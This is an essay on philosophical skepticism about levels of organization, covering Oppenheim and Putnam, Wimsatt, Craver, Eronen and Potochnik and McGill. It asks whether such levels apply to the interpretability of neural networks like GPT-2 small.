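# Skepticism about levels of organization and the interpretation of neural networks

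## What are levels of organization, and what are the parts of a neural network?

Levels of organization are supposed layers of nature in which the members of each layer consist of members of the layer below, as tissues consist of cells and cells of molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives a typical list: atoms, molecules, cells, tissues, organs, organisms, groups, populations, communities, ecosystems, landscapes and the biosphere. The modern idea goes back mostly to the organicists, biologists of the early twentieth century such as Joseph Woodger. They wanted a position between the mechanists, who thought living things were nothing more than their chemistry, and the vitalists, who thought life needed some non-physical force. They proposed that living things differ from non-living ones in how their parts are organized, and that this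 organization is a hierarchy.

Some philosophers of science now think that this picture is confused, or at least that biology could do without it. Their doubts raise the question of whether trained artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, come in levels. These networks also have parts within parts, and researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how they work inside, often describe their findings in terms of levels.

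### Composition

The main accounts of levels all start from composition, the relation of parts to the whole they make up. Composition puts things in an order. If a mitochondrion is part of a cell and the cell is part of a liver, then the mitochondrion is part of the liver, and a liver is never part of one of its own cells. But this order is not enough to sort things into layers. It ranks the mitochondrion below the liver that contains it, and does not rank that mitochondrion against a valve in somebody else's heart. The accounts have to add something to composition to get layers, and they differ mostly in what they add.

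The usual reason for expecting wholes within wholes comes from Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, which Povich and Craver retell in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*. Tempus has to hold every part in place until the entire watch is stable, while Hora builds stable sub-assemblies first and then joins them. Each time they are interrupted, Tempus loses the whole watch but Hora loses only the current sub-assembly, so Hora thrives. Simon concluded that evolved systems probably consist of nearly independent modules, which in turn consist of smaller ones. Povich and Craver take the parable to show that a modular system is more stable under random damage than a holistic one. They therefore think it misses the point to object that evolution doesn't put organisms together piece by piece.

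They do allow exceptions. A regular network of simple nodes may have no modules anywhere between the behavior of the whole and the activity of the single nodes, in which case it is a mechanism without intermediate levels. (An artificial neural network, drawn in the usual way as a grid of identical units, looks a good deal like that exception.)

### Oppenheim and Putnam's six layers

In 1958 the philosophers Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, used levels to describe how all of science might one day reduce to a single discipline. On their account, one theory reduces another if it explains every observation that the other explains, is at least as well systematized, and does not need some of the other's vocabulary. A *micro-reduction* is a reduction in which the reducing science studies the parts of the things that the reduced science studies. Importantly, micro-reductions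 can be chained together. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it absurd to expect subatomic physics to explain a psychological regularity directly. But if neurons explain psychology, biochemistry explains neurons, and atomic physics explains the molecules, then psychology has reduced to atomic physics in principle, even if the derivation would be hopeless in practice.

Oppenheim and Putnam count six levels of organization. From bottom to top, they are elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular plants and animals, and social groups.

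Oppenheim and Putnam set conditions that any such list must meet. It must have several levels, but finitely many, and a single lowest one. Anything above the lowest level must divide into things on the next level down, and nothing may have a part on a higher level than its own. The division into levels must also be natural by the standards of current science. A thing can belong to more than one level, since a cat is also a collection of atoms. The highest level a thing belongs to is its "proper" level.

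To rule out trivial reductions, they gave each level a list of the theoretical terms that scientists normally use for things on that level, and they required a reduction to that level to use only those terms. Otherwise, someone could invent the property "Tran", which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and claim to explain the transparency of water by saying that all of its atoms are Tran.

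Oppenheim and Putnam cited the nerve nets of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts as evidence that scientists had begun to explain animals in terms of their cells. These nets were networks of idealized neurons that either fire or don't. They could carry out any predetermined sequence of logical operations, and they provided hypothetical explanations of memory and shape recognition. The classic statement of the layered picture thus includes an ancestor of today's artificial neural networks as an example of how one layer might explain the next.

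Few philosophers still defend the picture in this form. Sciences don't match levels one to one. Povich and Craver observe that cytologists, anatomists and electrophysiologists all study cells. Cognitive neuroscience covers several supposed levels at once. Wholes also aren't always made up only of parts from the next level down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of blood, which is nominally a tissue but contains water and vitamins that aren't part of any cell.

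### Wimsatt's peaks of regularity

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, kept the claim that levels are a deep feature of the world but gave up on defining them strictly. His levels are compositional, with the wholes at one level serving as parts at the next. He distinguishes them from David Marr's three "levels" of explanation for a computing system, which he regards as levels of analysis. Wimsatt identifies levels by where regularities cluster. He describes a graph that plots how regular and predictable things are against their size, on a logarithmic axis. In a world like ours, he argues, the curve has local maxima, and each one is a level. Many reliable generalizations hold of things the size of atoms, and many hold of things the size of molecules, but fewer hold of things in between.

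The peaks exist because things of similar size tend to respond to the same forces and to interact mainly with each other. A speck of dust and a bacterium have almost nothing else in common, but water molecules jostle both of them about because they have roughly the same size and mass. Size is only a guide, though. A black hole as small as a bacterium, which physicists have seriously discussed, would not jiggle. It would respond to the average effect of the surrounding matter, while each nearby object would respond to the black hole as an individual. Wimsatt takes that asymmetry as a further sign of level, with the thing that responds to averages at the higher level. This criterion has the advantage of ranking things that are not parts of the same whole.

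The peaks are not just a convention, as an example from Wimsatt illustrates. He considers a rule on which every joining of two similar things into one makes a new level. This rule would be simpler and more elegant than anything in nature, but useless for identifying levels because it matches no regularities. After the first few divisions of a fertilized egg, for example, the cells stop dividing in step, and large organisms show no tendency to have cell counts near a power of two.

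Wimsatt also acknowledges that levels eventually break down. Further up the scale the peaks broaden and overlap, partly because organisms pick up useful information at any scale where they can find it. A human eye, for example, can detect a single photon. At some point composition no longer gives a clear order. Anatomy, physiology and genetics each divide an organism into parts differently, and it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist of physiological processes or the other way round. Wimsatt calls such partial ways of dividing up a system *perspectives*. When too many problems need several perspectives at once, the boundaries between perspectives also break down, leaving a *causal thicket*, where people disagree even about how to divide the system for study. He thought that neurophysiology, psychology and social life were mostly thickets. He also said that some connectionists,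 the researchers who modelled the mind with artificial networks, seemed to expect every interesting mental property to be spread across the whole network, where no local analysis could identify it.

The obvious complaint is that this account is vague. It is unclear which regularities count, how anyone would count them at a given size, and why the peaks should coincide with the steps of composition. Wimsatt's curves don't settle these questions because they are sketches of how various conceivable worlds might look. His best defense is what he calls *robustness*, the idea that we have grounds to call a thing real when several independent methods detect it. If levels are robust in this sense, no single criterion has to establish them on its own. Whether nature contains levels that robust is still an open question.

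### Levels of mechanisms

Carl Craver and William Bechtel's *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (2007) uses a much less demanding notion of levels, which applies only within a particular mechanism. A mechanism is a set of entities and activities organized so that together they produce some phenomenon, and a *component* is a part whose activity contributes to what the mechanism does. Let S be the whole and ψ (psi) what it does, and let X be a part and φ (phi) what X does. Craver's 2007 book defines X's φ-ing as being at a lower level than S's ψ-ing exactly when X's φ-ing is a component in the mechanism for S's ψ-ing. If X has components of its own, they are one level further down, and so on until there are no further components.

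The standard example is spatial memory in rodents, which Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, divides into four levels:

- At the top, a mouse learns its way around a maze.
- One level down, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a map of the surroundings.
- Below that, synapses in the hippocampus grow stronger when the cells on both sides are active together. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation, or LTP.
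- At the bottom, molecules do the work. The transmitter glutamate opens a pore in the NMDA receptor, magnesium ions block the pore until the receiving cell is active, and then calcium enters and sets off the chemical changes that strengthen the synapse.

Craver describes how neuroscientists found out that these things belong together. They intervened at one level and measured at another. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky put rats in a maze and recorded from single cells in the hippocampus. Some of the cells fired only when the rat was in a particular place and facing a particular way. This is a *top-down* experiment, in which researchers start the whole activity and watch the parts. It doesn't show that the cells matter to navigation, since their firing and the rat's navigation could be two effects of a common cause.

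In 1996 several groups ran the experiment in the other direction, *bottom-up*. They deleted the gene for one piece of the NMDA receptor in a single region of the mouse hippocampus, then measured the effects at every level. The synapses showed no LTP under normal conditions, the map cells responded to larger and blurrier areas, and the mice swam at random in a pool where normal mice soon learned to head straight for a hidden platform. But deleting a gene may do other damage. In a third experiment, from 1999, researchers instead gave adult mice more of a receptor subunit typical of young animals, and the mice learned faster and remembered for longer. Each design has a weakness that the others help to cover.

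Craver turned this practice into a test, *mutual manipulability*. X's φ-ing is a component of S's ψ-ing if X is part of S, some change to X's φ-ing would change S's ψ-ing, and some change to S's ψ-ing would change X's φ-ing. Passing this test is sufficient for being a component, but not necessary. For example, the walls around a car engine's pistons don't change as the engine runs, and a part with a backup can be disabled without affecting the whole.

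Critics, including Michael Baumgartner, argued that the test is incoherent. The test relies on the idea of an ideal intervention from theories of causation, where an intervention on a cause must not also change the effect directly. But nobody can intervene on a whole without also changing some of its parts, because the whole just is the organized parts. For much the same reason, Craver and Bechtel themselves deny that wholes and parts cause changes in one another.

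In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich conceded that the old wording invited this objection, and rewrote the test in terms of a process with a beginning and an end. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To test whether a sensory neuron is involved, experimenters first touch the head and check whether the neuron fires as the worm retreats. They then silence the neuron and check whether the worm fails to retreat when touched. Finally, they stimulate the neuron without touching the worm and check whether it retreats anyway. No step involves a whole acting on its own part. Together, the three experiments can show that the neuron's firing lies causally between the touch and the retreat.

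The new version also has a matching condition: the activity that experimenters produce or block in the neuron must be of the same kind as the activity they record when the worm behaves normally, and their ranges must overlap. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster but doesn't kill it, so extreme stimulation, which can kill the neuron, fails the condition when it does. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, dispute that the revision rescues the original idea. The disagreement is about what makes something a component, and for practical purposes the worm experiments are good evidence on either view.

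The drawback of this account is that its levels are strictly local. According to Povich and Craver, it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher level than horses, since the two are not components of one mechanism. Things at higher levels tend to be larger, but only because wholes are no smaller than their parts. The account also has no general rule for when two things are at the *same* level, which its proponents consider harmless but its critics do not.

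### The parts of GPT-2 small

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters, which an automatic training procedure sets. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters. It is tiny by current standards, which makes it convenient to study. It takes in a text as a sequence of up to 1,024 *tokens* (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. It uses the *transformer* design, as most large language models do.

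For every token in the text, the network keeps a list of 768 numbers, a vector called the *residual stream*. At first this vector encodes the token and its position. Twelve *layers* then act on it one after another, each reading the stream, computing something and adding the result back in. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into scores for possible next tokens.

The word "layer" can be misleading here, because a transformer's layers are stages in a sequence, and the fifth is not part of the sixth. Povich and Craver make the same point about the brain, where the "higher" visual area MT is downstream of area V1 and doesn't contain it.

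Each layer has two blocks. The first holds 12 *attention heads*, so the model has 144 in all. Heads move information from one position in the text to another, and each does so with four matrices that divide into two pairs. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine where the head looks. If $x_i$ is the vector that the head reads at position $i$, written as a row, the score for looking back from position $i$ to position $j$ is (leaving out some constant terms)

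$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}$$

where 64 is the width of a head. A standard function called softmax turns these scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one over the current and earlier positions. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head carries over once it has looked. It adds $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the stream at position $i$. Since the matrices only ever act in these pairs, one can study where a head looks and what it copies more or less separately.

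The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. It contains 3,072 *neurons*, for a total of 36,864 across the model. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a fixed curve, and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream. It has no inner structure worth studying. Wimsatt noticed this about connectionist models long before transformers. For the modeller, a neuron might as well be an indivisible atom, whereas a real neuron contains membranes and molecules.

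An *activation* is any number or vector that the network computes on the way to its output. Activations depend on the input text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Heads, neurons and layers are parts because engineers put them there. Researchers also claim to discover things that engineers did not put there, including features. A *feature* is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French. The network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, in which case the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends in that direction. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores far more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions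 at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The network can use these directions to represent features, with some interference between them, if few features are active at any one time.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that is said to carry out a particular task. A simple one continues repeated sequences. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer uses these marks to find the token that followed the current one last time, and raises that token's score as the next token. The circuit consists of the two heads and the connection between them, so it spans two layers.

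Researchers test such claims by *activation patching*, which replaces activations from one run of a model with activations from another. Suppose that GPT-2 small completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher saves one head's output from the Colosseum run, then runs the Eiffel Tower sentence again with that head's output replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Rome", the head carries something that affects the answer.

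Experiments on neural networks closely resemble the experiments on rodents that Craver described. Recording activations while the model completes a sentence is like recording from a rat in a maze, and patching is like interfering with the receptor. The matching condition seems to apply too, since forcing an activation to a value that ordinary text never produces may change the output without revealing anything about how the model ordinarily works. The network is much easier to study, because a researcher can read and set every number in it exactly.

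GPT-2 small has parts, and some of them are parts of others: a head is part of an attention block, the block is part of a layer, and the layer is part of the model. A skeptic about levels can accept all of this and still ask what anyone adds by saying that the heads form a level, or that features are at a lower level than circuits. The word "level" may mark a real division in the network that would settle whether a given head and a given feature are on the same level. Or it may be a loose way of reporting which parts make up which wholes, how large they are, and how much detail somebody has chosen to describe.

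## Why does Eronen think levels of mechanisms reduce to composition and scale?

The philosopher Markus Eronen accepts most of what Craver and Bechtel believe about mechanisms. He agrees that mechanisms have components, that many components are themselves mechanisms with components, and that explanations in neuroscience draw on all of these. But he doesn't think this shows that mechanisms form levels. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, argued this with examples from the retina, and Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, developed the argument into a general dilemma. In both papers, he holds that "level" can usefully mean composition (what is a component of what) or scale (how large or how fast things are), and that problems arise when people want it to mean something more.

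### What a theory of levels is for

Eronen begins by asking why anyone needs a theory of levels, a question he thinks earlier critics had mostly neglected. He finds four goals in the literature:

- to understand reduction, and more generally how parts explain wholes
- to describe how nature is organized
- to make sense of what scientists mean when they talk about levels
- to work out whether there is *downward causation*, in which something at a higher level causes a change at a lower one.

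Oppenheim and Putnam were mainly interested in reduction, but also in how nature is organized, which was Wimsatt's main concern. Craver and Bechtel want levels to serve all four goals. If simpler notions can meet every one of these goals, a separate notion of levels is unnecessary.

Eronen doesn't claim that the list is complete. Levels might also serve as a rough guide to what to study next, and he and Daniel Brooks later described them as such a heuristic.

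### Counting the phrase "cellular level"

Craver and Bechtel describe their kind of levels as ubiquitous in biology. To check, Eronen searched the full text of *The Journal of Neuroscience* from January 2004 to January 2014 for the phrase "cellular level". He found it in 572 of about 16,500 papers, or just under 3.5%. "Molecular level" appeared in 269 papers and "behavioral level" in 212. Two representative reviews of research on memory and LTP, which is Craver's main example, don't mention levels.

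The count shows little more than that neuroscientists can write most of their papers without these three phrases. The search would miss "at the level of single neurons", and it would catch uses that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Eronen also gives no figure to compare with the 3.5%. He thinks "scale" is the clearer notion, but he doesn't report how many papers contain "cellular scale", and the number is probably no higher. And a neuroscientist writing about a receptor's role in memory may take the whole hierarchy for granted without naming it. Eronen concedes that the point isn't decisive, and that levels may come up more often in ecology or in the study of proteins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which he co-wrote, describes references to levels as prominent in the life sciences, in research articles as well as textbooks.

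Eronen's textbook example is stronger because it concerns what "level" means. In his standard neuroscience textbook, Eric Kandel explains that the nervous system is prone to so many diseases partly because its cells vary so much "at the molecular level". This claim covers molecules in nerve cells throughout the body, which belong to countless different mechanisms, so Kandel can't mean levels in Craver and Bechtel's strictly local sense. Eronen adds that "level" in neuroscience most often refers to stages of processing, such as the retina and then the visual cortex. These stages, like the layers of a transformer, aren't parts of one another.

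### The same-level dilemma

Eronen's main argument is about what puts two things at the same level. In his 2007 book, Craver proposed that two things are at the same level only if they are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component of the other. As worded, this condition can only show that two things are not at the same level. But a later passage in the book suggests that Craver also meant it to be sufficient, and Eronen reads it that way. Bechtel's rule that the working parts of a mechanism make up a level has the same consequence.

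Eronen applies the rule to phototransduction, the process by which the retina turns light into electrical signals. The components of the whole mechanism, M, include the two kinds of light-sensitive cell, rods and cones. Let C1 be a rod, C2 a cone, and S1 a sodium channel in the rod, a pore that lets sodium ions through the cell's membrane. The rule puts the rod and the cone at the same level, as one would hope. How it treats the channel depends on whether the channel counts as a component of M or only of the rod.

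By Craver's test of mutual manipulability, it does count as a component of M. Blocking the channel changes how the retina responds to light, and shining light on the retina changes what the channel does. The rule then leads to a contradiction:

1. C1 and C2 are at the same level, because both are components of M and neither is a component of the other.
2. S1 and C2 are at the same level for the same reason. The rod's channel isn't a component of the cone, and the cone isn't a component of the channel.
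3. If two things are each at the same level as a third, they are at the same level as each other. So C1 and S1 are at the same level.
4. But S1 is a component of C1, so S1 is at a lower level than C1.

Giving up step 3's assumption that the same-level relation is transitive wouldn't solve the problem. The cone would still share a level with the rod, the rod's channel, the parts of that channel, and so on down, which Eronen considers absurd. Replacing mutual manipulability wouldn't help either, since any test that counts the components of components as components of the whole has the same result.

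The mistake is to infer that two things are at the same level because neither is above the other. This inference works for height, since two people are the same height if neither is taller. It fails for composition, because most pairs of things are not related as part and whole. Eronen's contradiction follows from this inference as soon as a mechanism has two separate components and one of them has a component of its own.

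The alternative is to count only *direct components*, those that aren't also components of another component of the same mechanism. The channel is a direct component of the rod, but not of M. Two things are then at the same level exactly when they are direct components of the same mechanism. The rule no longer needs the clause about neither being a component of the other, because direct components of one mechanism never contain each other. This version is consistent, and Eronen thinks it is closer to what Craver and Bechtel intended, but he objects to its consequences.

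Rods and cones contain the same kind of sodium channel, which plays the same role in both. But a channel in a rod and a channel in a cone are direct components of different cells, so the question of whether they are at the same level or different levels has no answer.

The same goes for things that act on each other. When a rod signals to a bipolar cell, the next cell along in the retina, the rod's vesicles release glutamate molecules, which attach to binding sites on the bipolar cell's receptors. The glutamate is a component of a vesicle and the binding site a component of a receptor, so they don't share a level. Yet Craver and Bechtel had argued that causation always occurs within a level. Taken literally, the two claims together imply that these cells can't communicate the way they do.

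Meanwhile, some very different things do share a level. The outer segment of a rod, which captures the light, may contain billions of light-sensitive molecules. It is a direct component of the rod's mechanism, but so is a single sodium ion in the cell, although Eronen puts the difference in scale at a factor of ten million or more. (He also gives the example of a single photon, which is less convincing, since one could call the photon an input to the mechanism and not a component of it.)

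Spatial memory doesn't have Craver's four levels under this version of the rule either. Receptors in different kinds of neuron no longer share a level, so there are a great many molecular levels instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these levels to small islands rather than layers that stretch across the mechanism.

Counting steps makes the same-level relation transitive, but it can also separate things of the same kind. Under this rule, two things are at the same level if they are the same number of steps below M, so the channels in the rod and the cone are both two steps down. But consider hydrogen, an example from the encyclopedia entry. It occurs within the lipid molecules of cell membranes and as free ions in oxidative phosphorylation, a process that supplies cells with energy and involves a membrane as another component. The free ions are one step down in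 that mechanism, while the hydrogen in the lipids is three steps down (membrane, lipid, hydrogen). The count also changes whenever biologists decide to recognize an extra stage between a cell and its molecules.

Eronen argues that composition relates parts to wholes, not to each other, so it can't determine whether two parts are at the same level. Another criterion, such as similar size or causal interaction, would have to determine that. But parts of a mechanism can also resemble or interact with things outside it, so the resulting levels wouldn't look much like Craver and Bechtel's.

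### Composition and scale as replacements

Eronen proposes keeping the version of the rule with direct components and admitting that it describes only composition. People may still call the direct components of a mechanism a "level", as long as they mean nothing more by the word.

Composition isn't enough on its own, though. A rod can cause a bipolar cell to fire and can also cause the release of glutamate, and these seem to be different kinds of effects. Composition doesn't capture the difference, because the glutamate isn't a component of the bipolar cell. Philosophers usually say glutamate is at a lower level, but Eronen says it belongs to a smaller scale, in both size and time.

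A scale needs only a measurable property, such as size, speed or the strength of a force. It is continuous, so "the scale of cells" is only a convenient range within it. It is also largely independent of composition. A component can't be larger than the whole it belongs to, but composition puts almost no other limit on their sizes. Oxygen molecules, for example, can be direct components of wholes as different in size as a steelmaking furnace, the atmosphere and the mechanism by which cells respire. Eronen thinks the traditional layers combined scale and composition, with wholes on higher layers, their parts on lower ones, and things of similar size on any given layer. He argues that size and composition don't follow this pattern in most of nature, so we should track them separately.

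Eronen then returns to the four goals. An explanation of phototransduction refers to the eye converting light into signals, rods changing their voltage, and molecules of retinal changing shape. Craver would call this explanation multilevel. Eronen thinks that word adds nothing to saying that the explanation refers to things at several stages of composition and on several scales. Reduction needs an asymmetry, since psychology might reduce to neuroscience but not the other way round. The standard definitions of theory reduction provide one without mentioning levels, by requiring the reducing theory to be in some sense more powerful, general or accurate. If psychology still seems "higher" than neurobiology, that is because it deals with whole people or brains and with slower processes, while neurobiology deals mainly with their components and with faster processes.

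On Eronen's view, nature's organization consists of compositional hierarchies and whatever patterns appear at different scales. Eronen points out that Wimsatt's peaks of regularity are compatible with this view because they are peaks on a scale of size. Scientists' talk of levels can also be read this way. When Kandel writes of the "molecular level", the phrase can be taken to mean the molecular scale in cells throughout the brain.

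Eronen divides supposed cases of downward causation into two kinds, neither of which leaves a special problem about levels. In the first, a whole mechanism acts on its own components. He thinks this never happens, because composition is a non-causal form of dependence. It doesn't seem right, for example, to say that the retina as a whole causes one of its own rods to fire. In the second, something large acts on something small. This happens all the time, as when an elephant squashes a fly.

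This is close to what Craver and Bechtel argued earlier. They explained apparent top-down causes as *mechanistically mediated effects*, which are hybrids of causation and composition. When light makes a retina respond, the change in a rod is part of the retina's response, and only the light is a cause. Eronen objects that their argument is really about composition, and that they made it harder to follow by adding the claim that causes and effects are at the same level. Craver, in *Levels* (2015), agrees that things of very different sizes can interact, and notes that a five-millimeter louse can attach to a thirteen-meter whale. Other philosophers, such as Woodward in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defend downward causation rather than explain it away.

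Eronen admits that getting rid of levels doesn't solve a well-known problem raised by Jaegwon Kim. Kim argued that a higher-level property, such as a mental state, can't cause a physical effect if that effect already has a sufficient physical cause. The worry is that two causes compete for one effect, and one can state it without mentioning levels.

Scale is a less complete replacement for levels than Eronen's 2015 paper suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cells vary so much in size that it is hard to find a range of size or time that corresponds to "the cellular level". A frog's egg, for instance, is a single cell and is larger than some entire animals. Biologists seem to group cells by what kind of thing each one is, which neither composition nor scale captures. Similarly, the sodium channels are the same size, but plenty of unrelated proteins are that size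 too, and it seemed wrong to separate the channels because they are of the same type. The obvious amendment is to add sameness of kind to the list of replacements. This is not a reason to bring back layers, since things of the same kind can occur at any stage of composition.

### Deflation or elimination

Eronen calls his view *deflationary* and denies that he is proposing to eliminate levels altogether. He thinks the word "level" is ambiguous between scale and composition. Once speakers specify which they mean, most existing talk of levels can continue and will be more precise.

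Not everyone has read Eronen this way. Umerez (2016) describes his 2015 paper as deflationary but his 2013 paper as eliminativist, and Woodward cites the 2013 paper for the view that talk of levels makes no clear sense. These readings have some basis, since in 2013 Eronen recommends abandoning the idea of a "same level" and the attempt to define levels. But he also uses the label "deflationary" there, and he allows people to use the word "level" if they explain in which sense. The two papers seem to differ mostly in tone. In the 2013 paper, Eronen puts more emphasis on the risk of keeping the word, which is that someone who says "level" and means composition will soon start to think that things can be at the same level of composition.

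### Craver gives up on "same level"

By the time Eronen's 2013 paper came out, Craver had told him privately that he no longer thought a rule for being at the same level was necessary. Craver sets out this position in *Levels*. He distinguishes the many uses of the word "level" by asking what kinds of things each use sorts, what puts two of them at different levels, and what puts two of them at the same level. For levels of size, all three questions have answers. For levels of mechanisms, the first two questions have answers, since these levels sort the activities of mechanisms and components, and a component is below its mechanism. The third has no useful answer, and Craver doesn't think every use of the word needs one. If two components of a mechanism aren't related as part and whole, they aren't at different levels. One may call this "the same level", but Craver thinks it has no significance.

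Craver presents a version of Eronen's puzzle, which he credits to the philosopher Lindley Darden. He considers it a problem only for those who insist that there must be a unique answer about which things share a level. Craver defines "same level" as "not at different levels", which readers may suspect is circular. He replies that it isn't, because he defines "different level" independently, in terms of components, and has only reversed the order in which people expect the definitions.

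So Craver accepts the derivation but denies that it matters. His account also answers some of Eronen's other objections. If things are at different levels only when one is a component of the other, then a ban on causation between levels applies only to wholes and their own components, and glutamate can act on a binding site. Craver also says that his levels of spatial memory follow a single chain of components, from one animal's navigation down to a receptor in one of its synapses. He isn't claiming that every receptor in the brain belongs to one bottom layer. He warns against moving from "this pyramidal cell is at a lower level than this hippocampus" to "cells are at a lower level than organs", because that brings back something like Oppenheim and Putnam's layers. Wanting to put every sodium channel on one level looks like an example of this mistake.

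The drawback is that Craver's levels now have little to do with what Kandel meant by "the molecular level", which covered molecules of all sorts anywhere in the nervous system. Craver can use other senses of "level" for this, such as levels of size. He thinks many of these senses are legitimate, though he allows that some uses of the word distort how the world is organized. But then the fact that biologists often talk about levels doesn't give much support to levels of mechanisms. Eronen's own response is blunter, as he thinks an account on which things can be at different levels, but never at the same one, isn't an account of levels.

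### Flat mechanisms

Some defenders of mechanistic explanation have gone further than Craver and described mechanisms as flat. In *Flat Mechanisms*, Fazekas (2018) argues that a whole is a *module*, a stable cluster of units within the same network of interactions as everything else, rather than something above its components. The cluster may be separated from its surroundings by a physical boundary, such as a membrane, or by its internal organization, such as feedback loops. Only some of its units still interact causally with the outside. The module's input and output are just the input and output of those units, so from outside the module behaves like a single unit.

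On this view, we explain how a rod works by looking at the units inside it instead of treating it as one unit. What people call levels are levels of abstraction, which are descriptions that give more or less detail about one set of interacting things. The rod's signal to the bipolar cell and the glutamate's arrival at the receptor are one exchange, described coarsely or finely, so there are no events on separate levels to connect. Eronen and Fazekas both reject layers, but they explain the appearance of layers differently. For Eronen, the glutamate really is smaller and faster than the cell, however anyone describes it, whereas Fazekas emphasizes the change of description.

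The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts Bechtel's more recent work (2017) and Craver and colleagues' 2021 revision of mutual manipulability as flat, though it notes that both keep the non-reductive commitments of the original account. Craver, Glennan and Povich might not accept the label. They now describe a mechanism as a chain of events that leads from an input to an output, with no large entity on top, but they insist that levels remain because the whole process is at a higher level than the activities that make it up. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues instead that the revision reduces the relation between a mechanism and its components to causal mediation.

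We can't settle the matter from the diagram alone. If a worm's neuron fires between the touch and the retreat, the firing is in the middle of the chain, which makes it neither high nor low. It is "lower" because it is part of the whole process from touch to retreat. So we can still speak of levels here, but only in the sense that Eronen already allows, as another word for composition.

### "Higher" and "lower" without "same"

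By this point Craver and Eronen agree about nearly all the facts, but they still disagree about whether Craver's ordering deserves to be called a system of levels. Craver himself mentions that "level" originally had to do with a balance and then came to mean a flat surface, such as a floor of a building. This history favors Eronen, because the point of a floor is that things can be on it together.

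Craver's levels are like ancestry without generations. Ancestry puts people in an order, and often they also fall into generations. But if two distant cousins have a child, and one parent is three generations below a shared ancestor while the other is four, the child is both four and five generations below that ancestor. Ancestry still orders everyone, but the child doesn't belong clearly to any one generation. Since Craver's levels provide only this kind of order, "nesting" would be a better name for them.

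The word "level" is harmless when "one level down" is just short for "among the components of this". But it makes sense to speak of *the* molecular level, to say that each level has its own laws, or to ask whether two attention heads are on the same level only if some rule assigns different things to the same level. Craver's account no longer has such a rule. Eronen therefore has the stronger argument about the word, although Craver hasn't lost anything he needs to explain how a particular mechanism works.

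A rule for deciding which things are at the same level is still possible if it draws on something besides composition. Eronen has since helped construct one for the debate over whether natural selection acts only on individual organisms or also on genes and groups. In *What are the 'Levels' in Levels of Selection?* (2025), Eronen and Ramsey argue that these "levels of selection" differ from the familiar levels of organization, though biologists often equate the two. They define a level as things that interact in ways that affect one another's fitness, which is roughly how many offspring they produce. If the parts of those things also interact in this way, the parts form a lower level, and if the things belong to groups that interact in this way, the groups form a higher one.

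This definition excludes some of the usual levels. Organs and tissues appear on most lists of levels of organization, but they needn't form a level of selection, and most of the molecules in a cell don't compete to reproduce. It also keeps the levels local. To find out whether selection acts on groups of vervet monkeys, biologists need to consider the monkeys and their groups, but not a general "level of organisms" that also includes oak trees.

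Eronen and Ramsey also call this approach deflationary, even though, unlike levels of mechanisms, it gives a criterion for when two things are at the same level. It can do so because the rule relies on how things interact, which is one of the additions Eronen's 2015 paper suggested composition would need. He doubted then that anyone could make such a rule work for levels of organization in general, but Eronen and Ramsey's rule is meant only to identify levels for questions about natural selection.

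## What do Potochnik, McGill and Kästner put in place of levels?

The philosopher Angela Potochnik and the ecologist Brian McGill published *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* in 2012, a year before Eronen's first paper. Eronen criticized one account of levels in detail, while Potochnik and McGill criticized the older picture of nature as a stack of layers, mostly with examples from ecology. They recommended giving up both the term "levels of organization" and the concept, and organizing ecology by scale instead. The philosopher Lena Kästner later proposed a different replacement, which starts from how researchers make their observations.

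Nearly all ecology textbooks use the layered picture to organize the subject. McGill learned ecology from one titled *Ecology: Individuals, Populations, and Communities*. Because of this picture, people expect things on higher levels to be more complex and to change more slowly, expect causes to act within a level, and tend to trust lower-level theories more. Potochnik and McGill argue that almost none of this follows from the fact that wholes have parts.

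### Uneven composition

Potochnik and McGill don't question that every whole has smaller parts. But for the parts to form a stack of layers, atoms would always have to make up molecules, populations would always have to make up communities, and so on, with nothing skipping a step. Several of their counterexamples come from the biologist Burton Guttman, who criticized levels in 1976. An ecosystem contains loose molecules, such as those in food waste, as well as populations. A tissue contains large molecules that hold its cells together. A polymer, which is a chain of smaller molecules, may also need single ions.

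Organisms are especially hard to fit into levels. Humans have organ systems, but also blood cells that carry oxygen more or less individually. The parts of a single-celled organism are pieces of a cell rather than whole cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a blue whale's gut bacteria, which are both parts of the whale and organisms themselves.

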